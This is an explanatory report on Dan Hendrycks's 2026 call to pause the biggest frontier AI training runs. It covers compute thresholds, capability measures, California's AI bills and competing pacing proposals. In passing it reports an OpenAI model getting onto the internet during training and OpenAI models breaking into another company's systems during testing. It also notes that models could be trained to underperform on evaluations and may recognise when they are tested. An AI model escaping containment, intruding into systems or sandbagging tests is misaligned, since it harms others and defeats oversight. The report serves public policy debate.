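# Dan Hendrycks's call for a pause on frontier AI training

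## What Hendrycks said at the DealBook Summit

On 18 November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models. He was speaking in New York at the DealBook Summit, a yearly conference that The New York Times holds for business leaders and politicians. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur on the same panel, replied that enforcing such a pause would require a surveillance state. The best-known earlier proposal to halt AI training, which the Future of Life Institute published as an open letter in March 2023, was for a six-month pause.

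The main written account of the panel is Constantin's (2026) *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, a report for the technology site The Next Web. The panel discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Michael Barbaro, host of the Times podcast The Daily, moderated. Hodak co-founded Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, which develops brain-computer interfaces. The other panelists were Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs, a maker of synthetic voices, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Delangue arrived with 18 minutes left.

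Hendrycks is a computer scientist who became known for building tests of what AI models can do. His organisation, a San Francisco non-profit, researches AI risk, helps other researchers enter the field, partly by running a computing cluster, and lobbies for policy. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

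Barbaro told the audience that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was due to list its shares on the Nasdaq the next morning. The Center for AI Safety had just released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

### Training, inference and compute

Hendrycks wants to stop one activity, training, and let another, inference, go on.

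A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training starts with random parameters, so the first predictions are useless. The computer compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, calculates which direction to move each parameter to make that token more probable, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use practice tasks instead. For example, the model attempts a programming problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A training run is this whole computation, or any large stage of it.

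Inference is what happens afterwards. The parameters stay fixed, and the model answers questions or does work for whoever is paying.

Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers have a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26 operations. Inference needs only the prediction step, so the same model uses about 10^12 operations for each token it writes. It would have to write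 about 100 trillion tokens before inference had used as many operations as training.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for a good data-centre chip, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for a little over three months. That needs a large data centre, or several working closely together, whereas inference can be spread over many smaller sites.

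In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026), the Center for AI Safety describes extra computing power as one of the main ways to make models more capable, but adds that engineers also find algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify, and the computing power used to train them, change over time.

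The last term, recursive self-improvement, refers to AI systems building their more capable successors with less and less human help. Writers use it for two different situations. Sayantani Biswas, in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, describes AI systems that help to develop newer versions of themselves, which already happens. Biswas reports that Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reserve the term for the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own, and note that some people expect this as early as the summer of 2027.

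A company can let a model write nearly all its code while people still choose the experiments, judge the results and decide what to train next. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, fears the later stage. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a Center newsletter that Hendrycks co-wrote, describes companies that aim to take people out of the process altogether, and warns of progress too quick for humans to follow. If training the successor model still takes one of the biggest runs, a pause on such runs would interrupt the loop at that point, but it would not stop a model from finding better algorithms in the meantime.

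### From the midterms to a "blunt intervention"

According to Constantin's account, Hendrycks said the results of the US midterm elections on 3 November showed how strongly voters feel about AI. In his view, this gives politicians room to act, and people in Washington can now openly discuss ideas such as a pause. He expects 2027 to be a very interesting year for regulation.

His own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had been more careful in its newsletter on the midterms, where it said it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the elections to Congress. It found the results clearer on data centres, which voters in ten states had voted on directly, but noted that local campaigns against data centres have mostly been about noise, the environment and electricity bills. A vote against a local data centre therefore does not necessarily show support for stopping AI training.

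Hendrycks then said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years, and so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

The failure of narrow rules does not by itself make a blunt one achievable. If AI companies were strong enough to block modest rules, they would probably fight a halt to their largest projects even harder, and with more reason. The argument therefore depends on Hendrycks's remark about the midterms. He seems to think that voters now care enough to outweigh the companies, and that they will rally behind a simple demand more readily than a technical one. The second point is an interpretation, and Constantin does not report Hendrycks saying it.

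Hendrycks proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models, which do one kind of task. His examples were voice models and AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Companies represented on the panel make both kinds of model. Laboratories could keep selling inference, so their existing products would stay on the market and continue to earn money.

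Hendrycks also listed work the companies could do in the meantime. They could make their models more reliable and secure, and help patch the software of critical infrastructure. They could also close jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when someone uses them. Little of this obviously requires a larger model than those already in use, so it is compatible with a halt to the biggest training runs. It is unclear whether companies would assign their engineers to this work once they could no longer train bigger models.

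Hendrycks also said that the frontier laboratories other than Google put few people on healthcare because their revenue comes from coding, and that at some of them the healthcare team is one person or nobody. These staffing figures rest on his word. The point could be used to answer the objection that a pause would delay cures, but only in part, because medical researchers elsewhere may use a laboratory's general-purpose model every day even if the laboratory has no healthcare team.

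### The charge against Anthropic

Hendrycks also accused Anthropic of having no safety plan. Taken literally, that is hard to defend, because Anthropic has had a written plan for managing risk as its models grow more capable, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian report on the dispute, explains that the company originally promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without the protections the policy required. Anthropic might therefore have had to stop its own development while competitors carried on. In February 2026, it published a third version of the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

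It would be fairer to say that Anthropic has a plan, but one that no longer obliges it to stop. Hendrycks made a similar argument the same day in the press release for the statement. In Exame's paraphrase, he said a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while it weakens its earlier commitments. Exame also cautions that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct and involved no technical test of its models. A company could loosen a promise and still build models carefully, or keep a promise whose thresholds were badly chosen.

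The February change matters more to the case for a pause than the accusation does. Under the old policy, one company had committed itself to pausing under certain conditions. If a developer known for caution will no longer make that promise while its rivals keep going, voluntary restraint looks like a poor basis for a pause, and anyone who wants training to stop has to look to governments.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, appeared at the summit on the same day. When an interviewer asked him about Anthropic's safety practices, he replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Because Altman is a competitor and Anthropic was about to offer shares, his answer is better evidence of how little the leading companies can see of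 each other's work than of whether Anthropic is safe. Altman said that the moment called for more caution, and asked for shared safety standards and greater transparency between companies. He also rejected the idea that people cannot align increasingly powerful systems, that is, make them pursue what their developers and users intend. TheWrap reported that he wanted safety and monitoring to keep pace with capabilities, which falls well short of a pause.

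### Hodak's objection

Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". People could agree or disagree with him about this whether or not they share Hendrycks's beliefs about the danger.

The difficulty behind it is real. Chips that train a model can also run a finished one, and from outside the building a forbidden training run may look much like permitted work. Someone has to be able to tell them apart, and how intrusive that becomes depends largely on how small a run the rule must catch. It is much easier for a regulator to find 30,000 chips working together for three months than a run on a few dozen machines. Hodak's phrase suits a ban on training in general, but Hendrycks was asking for a halt to the biggest runs, with exceptions.

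### Whether AGI has already arrived

Hodak also said on the panel that today's models already count as AGI. There is no agreed definition of AGI, so whether they do depends largely on which one a speaker uses. Hendrycks had put his name to an unusually exact definition a year earlier.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Hendrycks, Dawn Song, Christian Szegedy and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence based on a century of testing, to divide intelligence into ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, seeing, hearing, and speed. A model can earn up to ten points on a set of tasks for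 each ability, and a score of 100 would mean that it had reached the level of a well-educated adult in all ten.

On this scale GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. The gains were very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Neither could retain what it learned from one day's work to the next, as any new employee does. Developers used workarounds such as giving the model a very long text to read at the start of each session or letting it search its old notes, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think these cover the gap rather than close it. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a model that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be something like a brilliant person with amnesia.

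Those scores belong to models more than a year older than the ones Hodak was talking about, so they cannot refute him. They do suggest that, under the stricter definition, he would have to show that no ability still scores near zero. A defender of Hodak might answer that this standard is wrong. If a system can do most of the mental work that people give it, it shouldn't matter that it keeps its memories in a file instead of its parameters, just as it doesn't matter that an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. The other side replies that learning on the job is a large part of what makes people useful in so many different jobs, and that a model that must look everything up again will fail in ways that a test of separate tasks does not reveal. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about a given model and still disagree about whether the word applies to it.

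The proposed pause does not depend on the term "AGI", because Hendrycks defined it by the size of a training run and the breadth of the model it produces. It would hold back the same larger models whether or not Hodak is right. If he is, AGI is already on sale and would stay on sale under the proposal. If current models still fall short on memory or something else, some of the models held back might have closed the gap.

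An AI could also be dangerous without a full score. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes AGI from several more specific kinds of system, including an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can do all AI research and development without people. A model could be slow or poor at hearing and still do either. Conversely, a model might pass all ten tests and be no better at AI research than an ordinary well-educated adult, who could not build a frontier model.

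The dispute may still affect how people hear the warning. If AGI has already arrived and ordinary life has gone on, listeners could reasonably doubt forecasts that tie disaster to its arrival. But that is a weaker reason to doubt a proposal about what companies should be allowed to train next.

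## What the pause would stop and what it would allow

Hendrycks described his pause in a few sentences on a conference stage, and a law would need much more detail. He said what should stop, for how long, and what could continue. But Constantin gives no figure for the "biggest" training runs and no condition that would end the pause, and she names no body that would decide either.

### The terms of the proposal

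An indefinite pause has no end date, but it need not be permanent. Legislators could keep it in force until they repealed it, in which case its length would depend on politics. Or they could have it lapse once developers met some condition, such as having a dependable way to monitor what a model is doing, which would give companies a reason to spend the pause working towards it. The work Hendrycks recommended for the meantime, such as closing jailbreaks, could be a starting point for such a condition, but Constantin does not report him presenting it as one.

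In the autumn of 2026, two companies voluntarily stopped or postponed training, and each decided when to start again. On 20 September an internal OpenAI model got onto the internet during training through a fault in the network filters. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an opinion column. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported for Axios that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until at least January. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin training. Under a pause imposed by law, someone other than the companies would have to decide when training could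 start.

It is hard to say how long an "indefinite" pause might last in practice. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* says that a global pause on frontier training could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Like Hendrycks's proposal, the pause it describes would let inference continue.

"Biggest training runs" has to mean runs above a fixed size, or above the size of the largest run that anyone had completed by a fixed date. If it meant the largest runs under way at any moment, regulators who stopped the top few would then have to stop the next few, and eventually runs that worry nobody.

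Either way, it refers to training, not release. A company could still release a model it had finished before the pause began, so AI products might keep improving for some months after training had stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws the same distinction, saying that a rule requiring laboratories to hold back finished models for testing does not slow the growth of capabilities.

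The exception for AlphaFold would matter only if the limit on training compute were very low, or if someone wanted to train a narrow model on a far greater scale. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores in about eleven days, using less than 10^22 operations. That is under a ten-thousandth of 10^26, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply. Voice models are harder to classify. A program that reads text aloud does one job, but many voice assistants are general language models with speech input and output added. An exception for anything that speaks would cover those assistants too, so the exception has to depend on the range of things a model can do.

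Researchers at a laboratory that sells inference also use its existing models to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train. The call for a pause leaves open whether this could continue, which is a serious gap for anyone who worries mainly about recursive self-improvement. Other proposals deal with this directly. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes a recommendation from the state's governor that would let California cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research.

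Some of the work Hendrycks would allow is itself training. Patching a power grid's software takes engineers and inference, but to close a jailbreak, developers usually collect examples of it and adjust the model's parameters until the jailbreak no longer works. A rule against all further training of large models would forbid that too.

### Writing a size limit

A size limit needs a number and a rule for which operations count toward it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has both. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning (practice on tasks that a checker scores) or other material changes that the developer makes to an existing model.

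Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 9.5 × 10^25, is just under the threshold of 10^26. Another round of reinforcement learning a few months later, at 10^25 operations, would bring the same model's total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

SB 53 is also confined to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A drafter could take Hendrycks's exception for narrow models almost directly from this definition. But the pause would require a developer to stop training a covered model, whereas SB 53 lets training continue and imposes duties such as reporting serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish their safety plans under SB 53.

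*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why operations became the usual yardstick. For several years, developers made progress mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators could track. Engineers had also found that a model's quality varied regularly with the size of its training run, so a regulator who knew the size could roughly predict the quality.

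### Most of 2026's Claude models are below the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published figures that make 10^26 operations look like a poor threshold for a pause. His essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is mainly about a different yardstick, but in it he discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Claude takes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

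In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted McCandlish's clarification that the figure covers all of training, including reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore did not get under the threshold by leaving out the later stages. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the thread, pointed out that "most" is not "all", and thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

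If Nesov is right, a pause at 10^26 would have stopped Anthropic from training its very largest models but allowed nearly everything else it released in 2026. The company could keep training new models just below the limit, and better algorithms would make each more capable than the last. The pause would still remove the easiest way to turn money into capability, but it would fall far short of halting progress at the frontier, which is what most people would take a pause to mean.

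This weakness predates Kaplan's figures. A company's newest model need not come from its biggest training run. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, added a note to an article saying Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison 2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. OpenAI did not have enough spare chips to continue that trend, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

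The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic had treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He explained that rules relying on the higher threshold had not covered the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during testing. He also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might newly cover more of its models than of theirs.

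Anthropic's recommendation is to regulate models while their training continues, and a ban at the same threshold would be much more restrictive. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 3,000 chips can complete a run of 10^25 operations in a little over three months, so many more companies could do one. Wherever the limit is set, if two companies can build equally capable models but one needs three times as many operations, the limit stops that company first, even though its model is no more dangerous.

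None of this refutes Hendrycks, who did not propose 10^26. But he, or whoever drafts the law, can't adopt the best-known American threshold and assume that the frontier lies above it.

### A limit set by capability

The alternative is to measure what comes out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that sits somewhere between size and capability in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is the pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

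loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, which means, with natural logarithms, that it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's models started to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. Pachocki expects further large changes in what models can do at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

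Hendrycks wants developers to agree on limits, including a minimum loss for their models, that none of them will cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The milestone is a condition for ending a pause, so he could adopt it however he defined "biggest".

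Kaplan replied that loss misses too much, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5. Its later model o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 was clearly more capable. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses. Pachocki himself lists this problem among the weaknesses of his measure.

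A limit on the capability score itself would restrict those models in order of capability. For example, a ceiling of 145 would have allowed GPT-4.5 and forbidden o3. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* already places models from different companies on a single scale, and the AGI score that Hendrycks helped develop could serve the same purpose.

A company can calculate the size of a training run before starting it, and an inspector can compare that figure with the company's chips and electricity use. But nobody can test a model before it exists. To obey a capability limit, a developer would have to test the model repeatedly during training and stop as it approached the ceiling, and by then it might have built most of what the rule was meant to prevent. Tests can also mislead, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and Pachocki expects future models to become better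 at recognising when they are being evaluated. And since the score is roughly an average, a model could be under the ceiling and still be unusually good at breaking into computers.

Kaplan prefers to combine capability scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. For a pause, the simplest combination might use the number of operations to decide which training runs a developer must report and capability to decide which it must stop. That would be more accurate than a single number but much less simple, and simplicity seems to be part of what Hendrycks wants from a "blunt" measure.

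### Four difficult cases

Further reinforcement learning on an existing model is probably the most important case. If the rule applies to each run separately, a company could take a model it finished before the pause and train it on programming tasks indefinitely in a series of modest runs. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests how much the model might improve. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* makes the general point that some training techniques produce more capability from the same compute than others, and gives reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning, as the clearest example.

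SB 53's way of counting closes that gap, but once a model's total is over the limit, every further adjustment is over it too, including one that fixes a jailbreak. A drafter could permit a small allowance for repairs. For a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, an allowance of 1% would be 2 × 10^24, which is more than enough to teach a model to refuse a jailbreak and might also be enough to make it meaningfully better at programming. The allowance would need a second test, perhaps that the model's capability score must not rise. Otherwise the developer would have to sort its own work into safety and capability. Anthropic already does this under a voluntary rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches complains that the company decides for itself which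 work counts as safety.

Many small runs raise a related problem. If each run continues from the parameters the last one left, they are stages in the training of one model, and a cumulative count adds them together. But a company might instead train ten specialist models from scratch at 2 × 10^25 operations each, for programming, law, chemistry and so on, and sell them behind a single chat window that passes each question to the right one. Together they would take 2 × 10^26 operations, though no single model would exceed 10^26. Whether the rule covers them depends on whether it applies to models or to products. The rule is even less likely to cover the thousands of small experiments a company runs to find a better training method, since many of them produce no model that anyone would use.

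In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's total computing power that goes to improving capabilities, rather than counting runs. In their example, a company reduces the share of its compute used for such research from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. The limit would cover both the ten specialists and the thousands of experiments. However, it requires an agreed boundary between capability research and other research, and detailed records of what every chip is doing. It therefore loses the main advantage of a rule about the biggest runs, which is that an inspector needs to look at only a few enormous projects.

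In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). If a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens and a student with 50 billion parameters is trained on all of them, then by the rules of thumb given earlier, training the student takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 1.5 × 10^24 operations, and generating the tokens takes about 5 × 10^24. The European Union's AI Act, whose own line is at 10^25, counts generating artificial training data as part of training, but the two figures add up to only 6.5 × 10^24, so the student is under either line.

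It seems better to leave distillation out of the rule. If a student model's total included the operations used to train its teacher, almost any new model would be over the limit, because so much of the text on the internet now comes from large models. Leaving distillation out means accepting that it would spread existing capabilities widely during a pause, since a student can come close to its teacher with a fraction of the compute. Distillation would do less to push the frontier forward, because the pause would stop developers from training larger teachers.

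The last case is a biology model built on a general one. AlphaFold was trained on protein data to produce protein structures, and it cannot write software. Today a developer might take a large language model, train it further on genetic sequences and laboratory reports, and sell it as a tool for biologists. This model has a narrow purpose, but it is very large if its training compute is counted cumulatively. It can probably still write code and argue about law, because further training on one subject does not reliably remove a model's abilities in others.

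An exception based on purpose would let a company train a new frontier model and call it a biology tool. An exception based on abilities would require the developer to show that the model lacks general abilities, which is hard. A stricter version would exempt only models trained from the start on one kind of data. That would allow AlphaFold but exclude some of the more useful medical tools, at least where they need a new and larger general model. Tools built on existing models could still go ahead within the repair allowance. Even a narrow biology model might help someone design a pathogen, so the exception makes most sense if the main danger comes from general systems that act on their own.

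### How the proposal differs from its relatives

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not say how to measure power. The laboratories did not stop. Later that year Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, in an interview for Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, called the six months arbitrary. In the scheme he and his co-authors proposed, developers would run specific tests, and if a model failed, all frontier developers would pause until it was shown to be safe enough. There might be many such pauses. Hendrycks thinks the time for a pause has already come, and his proposal does not require a failed test first.

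In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories want the prohibition to stay until there is broad scientific consensus that such a system can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hendrycks's pause also has no set end date, but it lacks such conditions for ending. The prohibition is narrower in one respect, because a company could keep training larger models as long as they fell short of superintelligence. It is difficult to know beforehand which training run would produce superintelligence, and limiting the size of runs is one way to avoid that problem.

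In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Pachocki, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, and quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of them and found that they did not want a pause. Their aim, in a line Reece (2026) quoted on his blog, was to have "the option to buy time".

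Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he asked companies to slow down in practice. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Pacing means giving companies time to make each model safe and giving outsiders a way to confirm it, but he wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

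AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more loosely than Amodei does, as controlling when AI above a chosen level of capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. An indefinite pause would be the extreme case of pacing under that definition, whereas Amodei's definition rules it out.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passage of time |
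| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; governments would build the tools for a slowdown | No term | No condition |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | No training outright; capabilities would grow more slowly | No fixed term | No end date; evaluators would check each company's safety work |
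| Hendrycks, November 2026 | The biggest training runs, except for narrow models | Indefinitely | Left open |

On 30 November, twelve days after the summit, Amodei published a second essay with principles for a federal law, which made the practical difference between his position and Hendrycks's clearer. According to Infobae, one principle is a speed limit under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next. If a company takes six months to get from one model to the next, and none of that work can start without the new model, a 90-day wait would stretch the six months to about nine. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Hendrycks's proposal would block any model that needed a training run above its limit until somebody lifted the pause.

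Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal the same day. It would limit how far AI may surpass people and raise those limits as safety improved. Infobae notes that they too name no figure, timetable or arbiter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a condition for starting a pause, but it depends on the judgement of a single company, which no longer has a formal commitment to pause on its own.

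## Why Hendrycks gave up on narrower rules

Hendrycks told the summit that AI companies had blocked the narrow technical rules he used to favour, but Constantin does not report which rules he meant. The obvious candidate is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that he helped write and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. But Newsom signed another AI safety law a year later, and New York soon followed, so Hendrycks's argument depends partly on whether those laws gave him what he had wanted.

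### From a warning to a bill

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. According to VentureBeat, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of experts. None of the three had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter two months earlier. The Center's statement called reducing the risk a global priority but proposed no specific action. Hendrycks told The New York Times that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. Leaving them out also let companies sign without accepting any rule.

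Hendrycks and two colleagues wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that June. It recommended making developers of general-purpose AI legally liable for harm, documenting training data, and keeping people in charge of important decisions. In an undated interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hendrycks said it would be reasonable for lawmakers to make AI companies keep their voluntary commitments. A company could follow all of these rules and still train larger models.

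He was also sceptical of pauses. In a 2025 paper on deterrence between states, he and his co-authors dismissed a voluntary international moratorium as unrealistic because no country could check that its rivals were complying. A pause imposed by law would not be voluntary, but compliance would still have to be checked. About a week before the summit, his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, was still cautious. It wrote in its newsletter on the midterms that preventing a catastrophe may "require regulations targeting the development process itself", but that it was unclear whether stronger measures such as a pause would win broad support.

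### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's political arm, was one of the bill's three sponsors. In California, sponsors are organisations that propose a bill and campaign for it.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and to some modified versions of them. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year from 2026. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety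 incident and could not punish employees who raised concerns. If a violation led to serious harm, the state's attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that it covered any developer doing business in the state, so a company would gain nothing by moving. Meta had a stronger objection. It publishes the parameters of some models, which anyone can then modify. If a developer might be liable for what strangers do with its model, the safest course is not to publish it. Supporters replied that a developer should consider foreseeable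 misuse before taking a step it cannot reverse.

Anthropic took a position in between. It asked for changes, and legislators made many of them. One change limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and another dropped a planned regulator. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

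Hendrycks has described this history less generously. Musk had publicly backed the bill, and in Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025) Hendrycks said that no other AI company had officially supported it. That is true if "officially" means an outright endorsement, but it leaves out the letter in which Anthropic told the governor that the bill was probably worth having. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety now goes further and alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. For SB 1047, the allegation and Anthropic's account are both consistent with what happened. Anthropic asked for a less demanding bill and gave it lukewarm support when it got one.

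Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, the Senate by 32 to 1 on its first vote, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Hendrycks blamed pressure from Silicon Valley and described the fight to Observer as "public safety vs. corporate power". Companies had lobbied hard against the bill, but Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and some prominent academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also opposed it. It is unclear how much each of them influenced Newsom.

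The reason Newsom gave also counts against Hendrycks's new proposal. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The proposed pause also selects models by size, and it explicitly exempts specialised ones.

### The laws that passed

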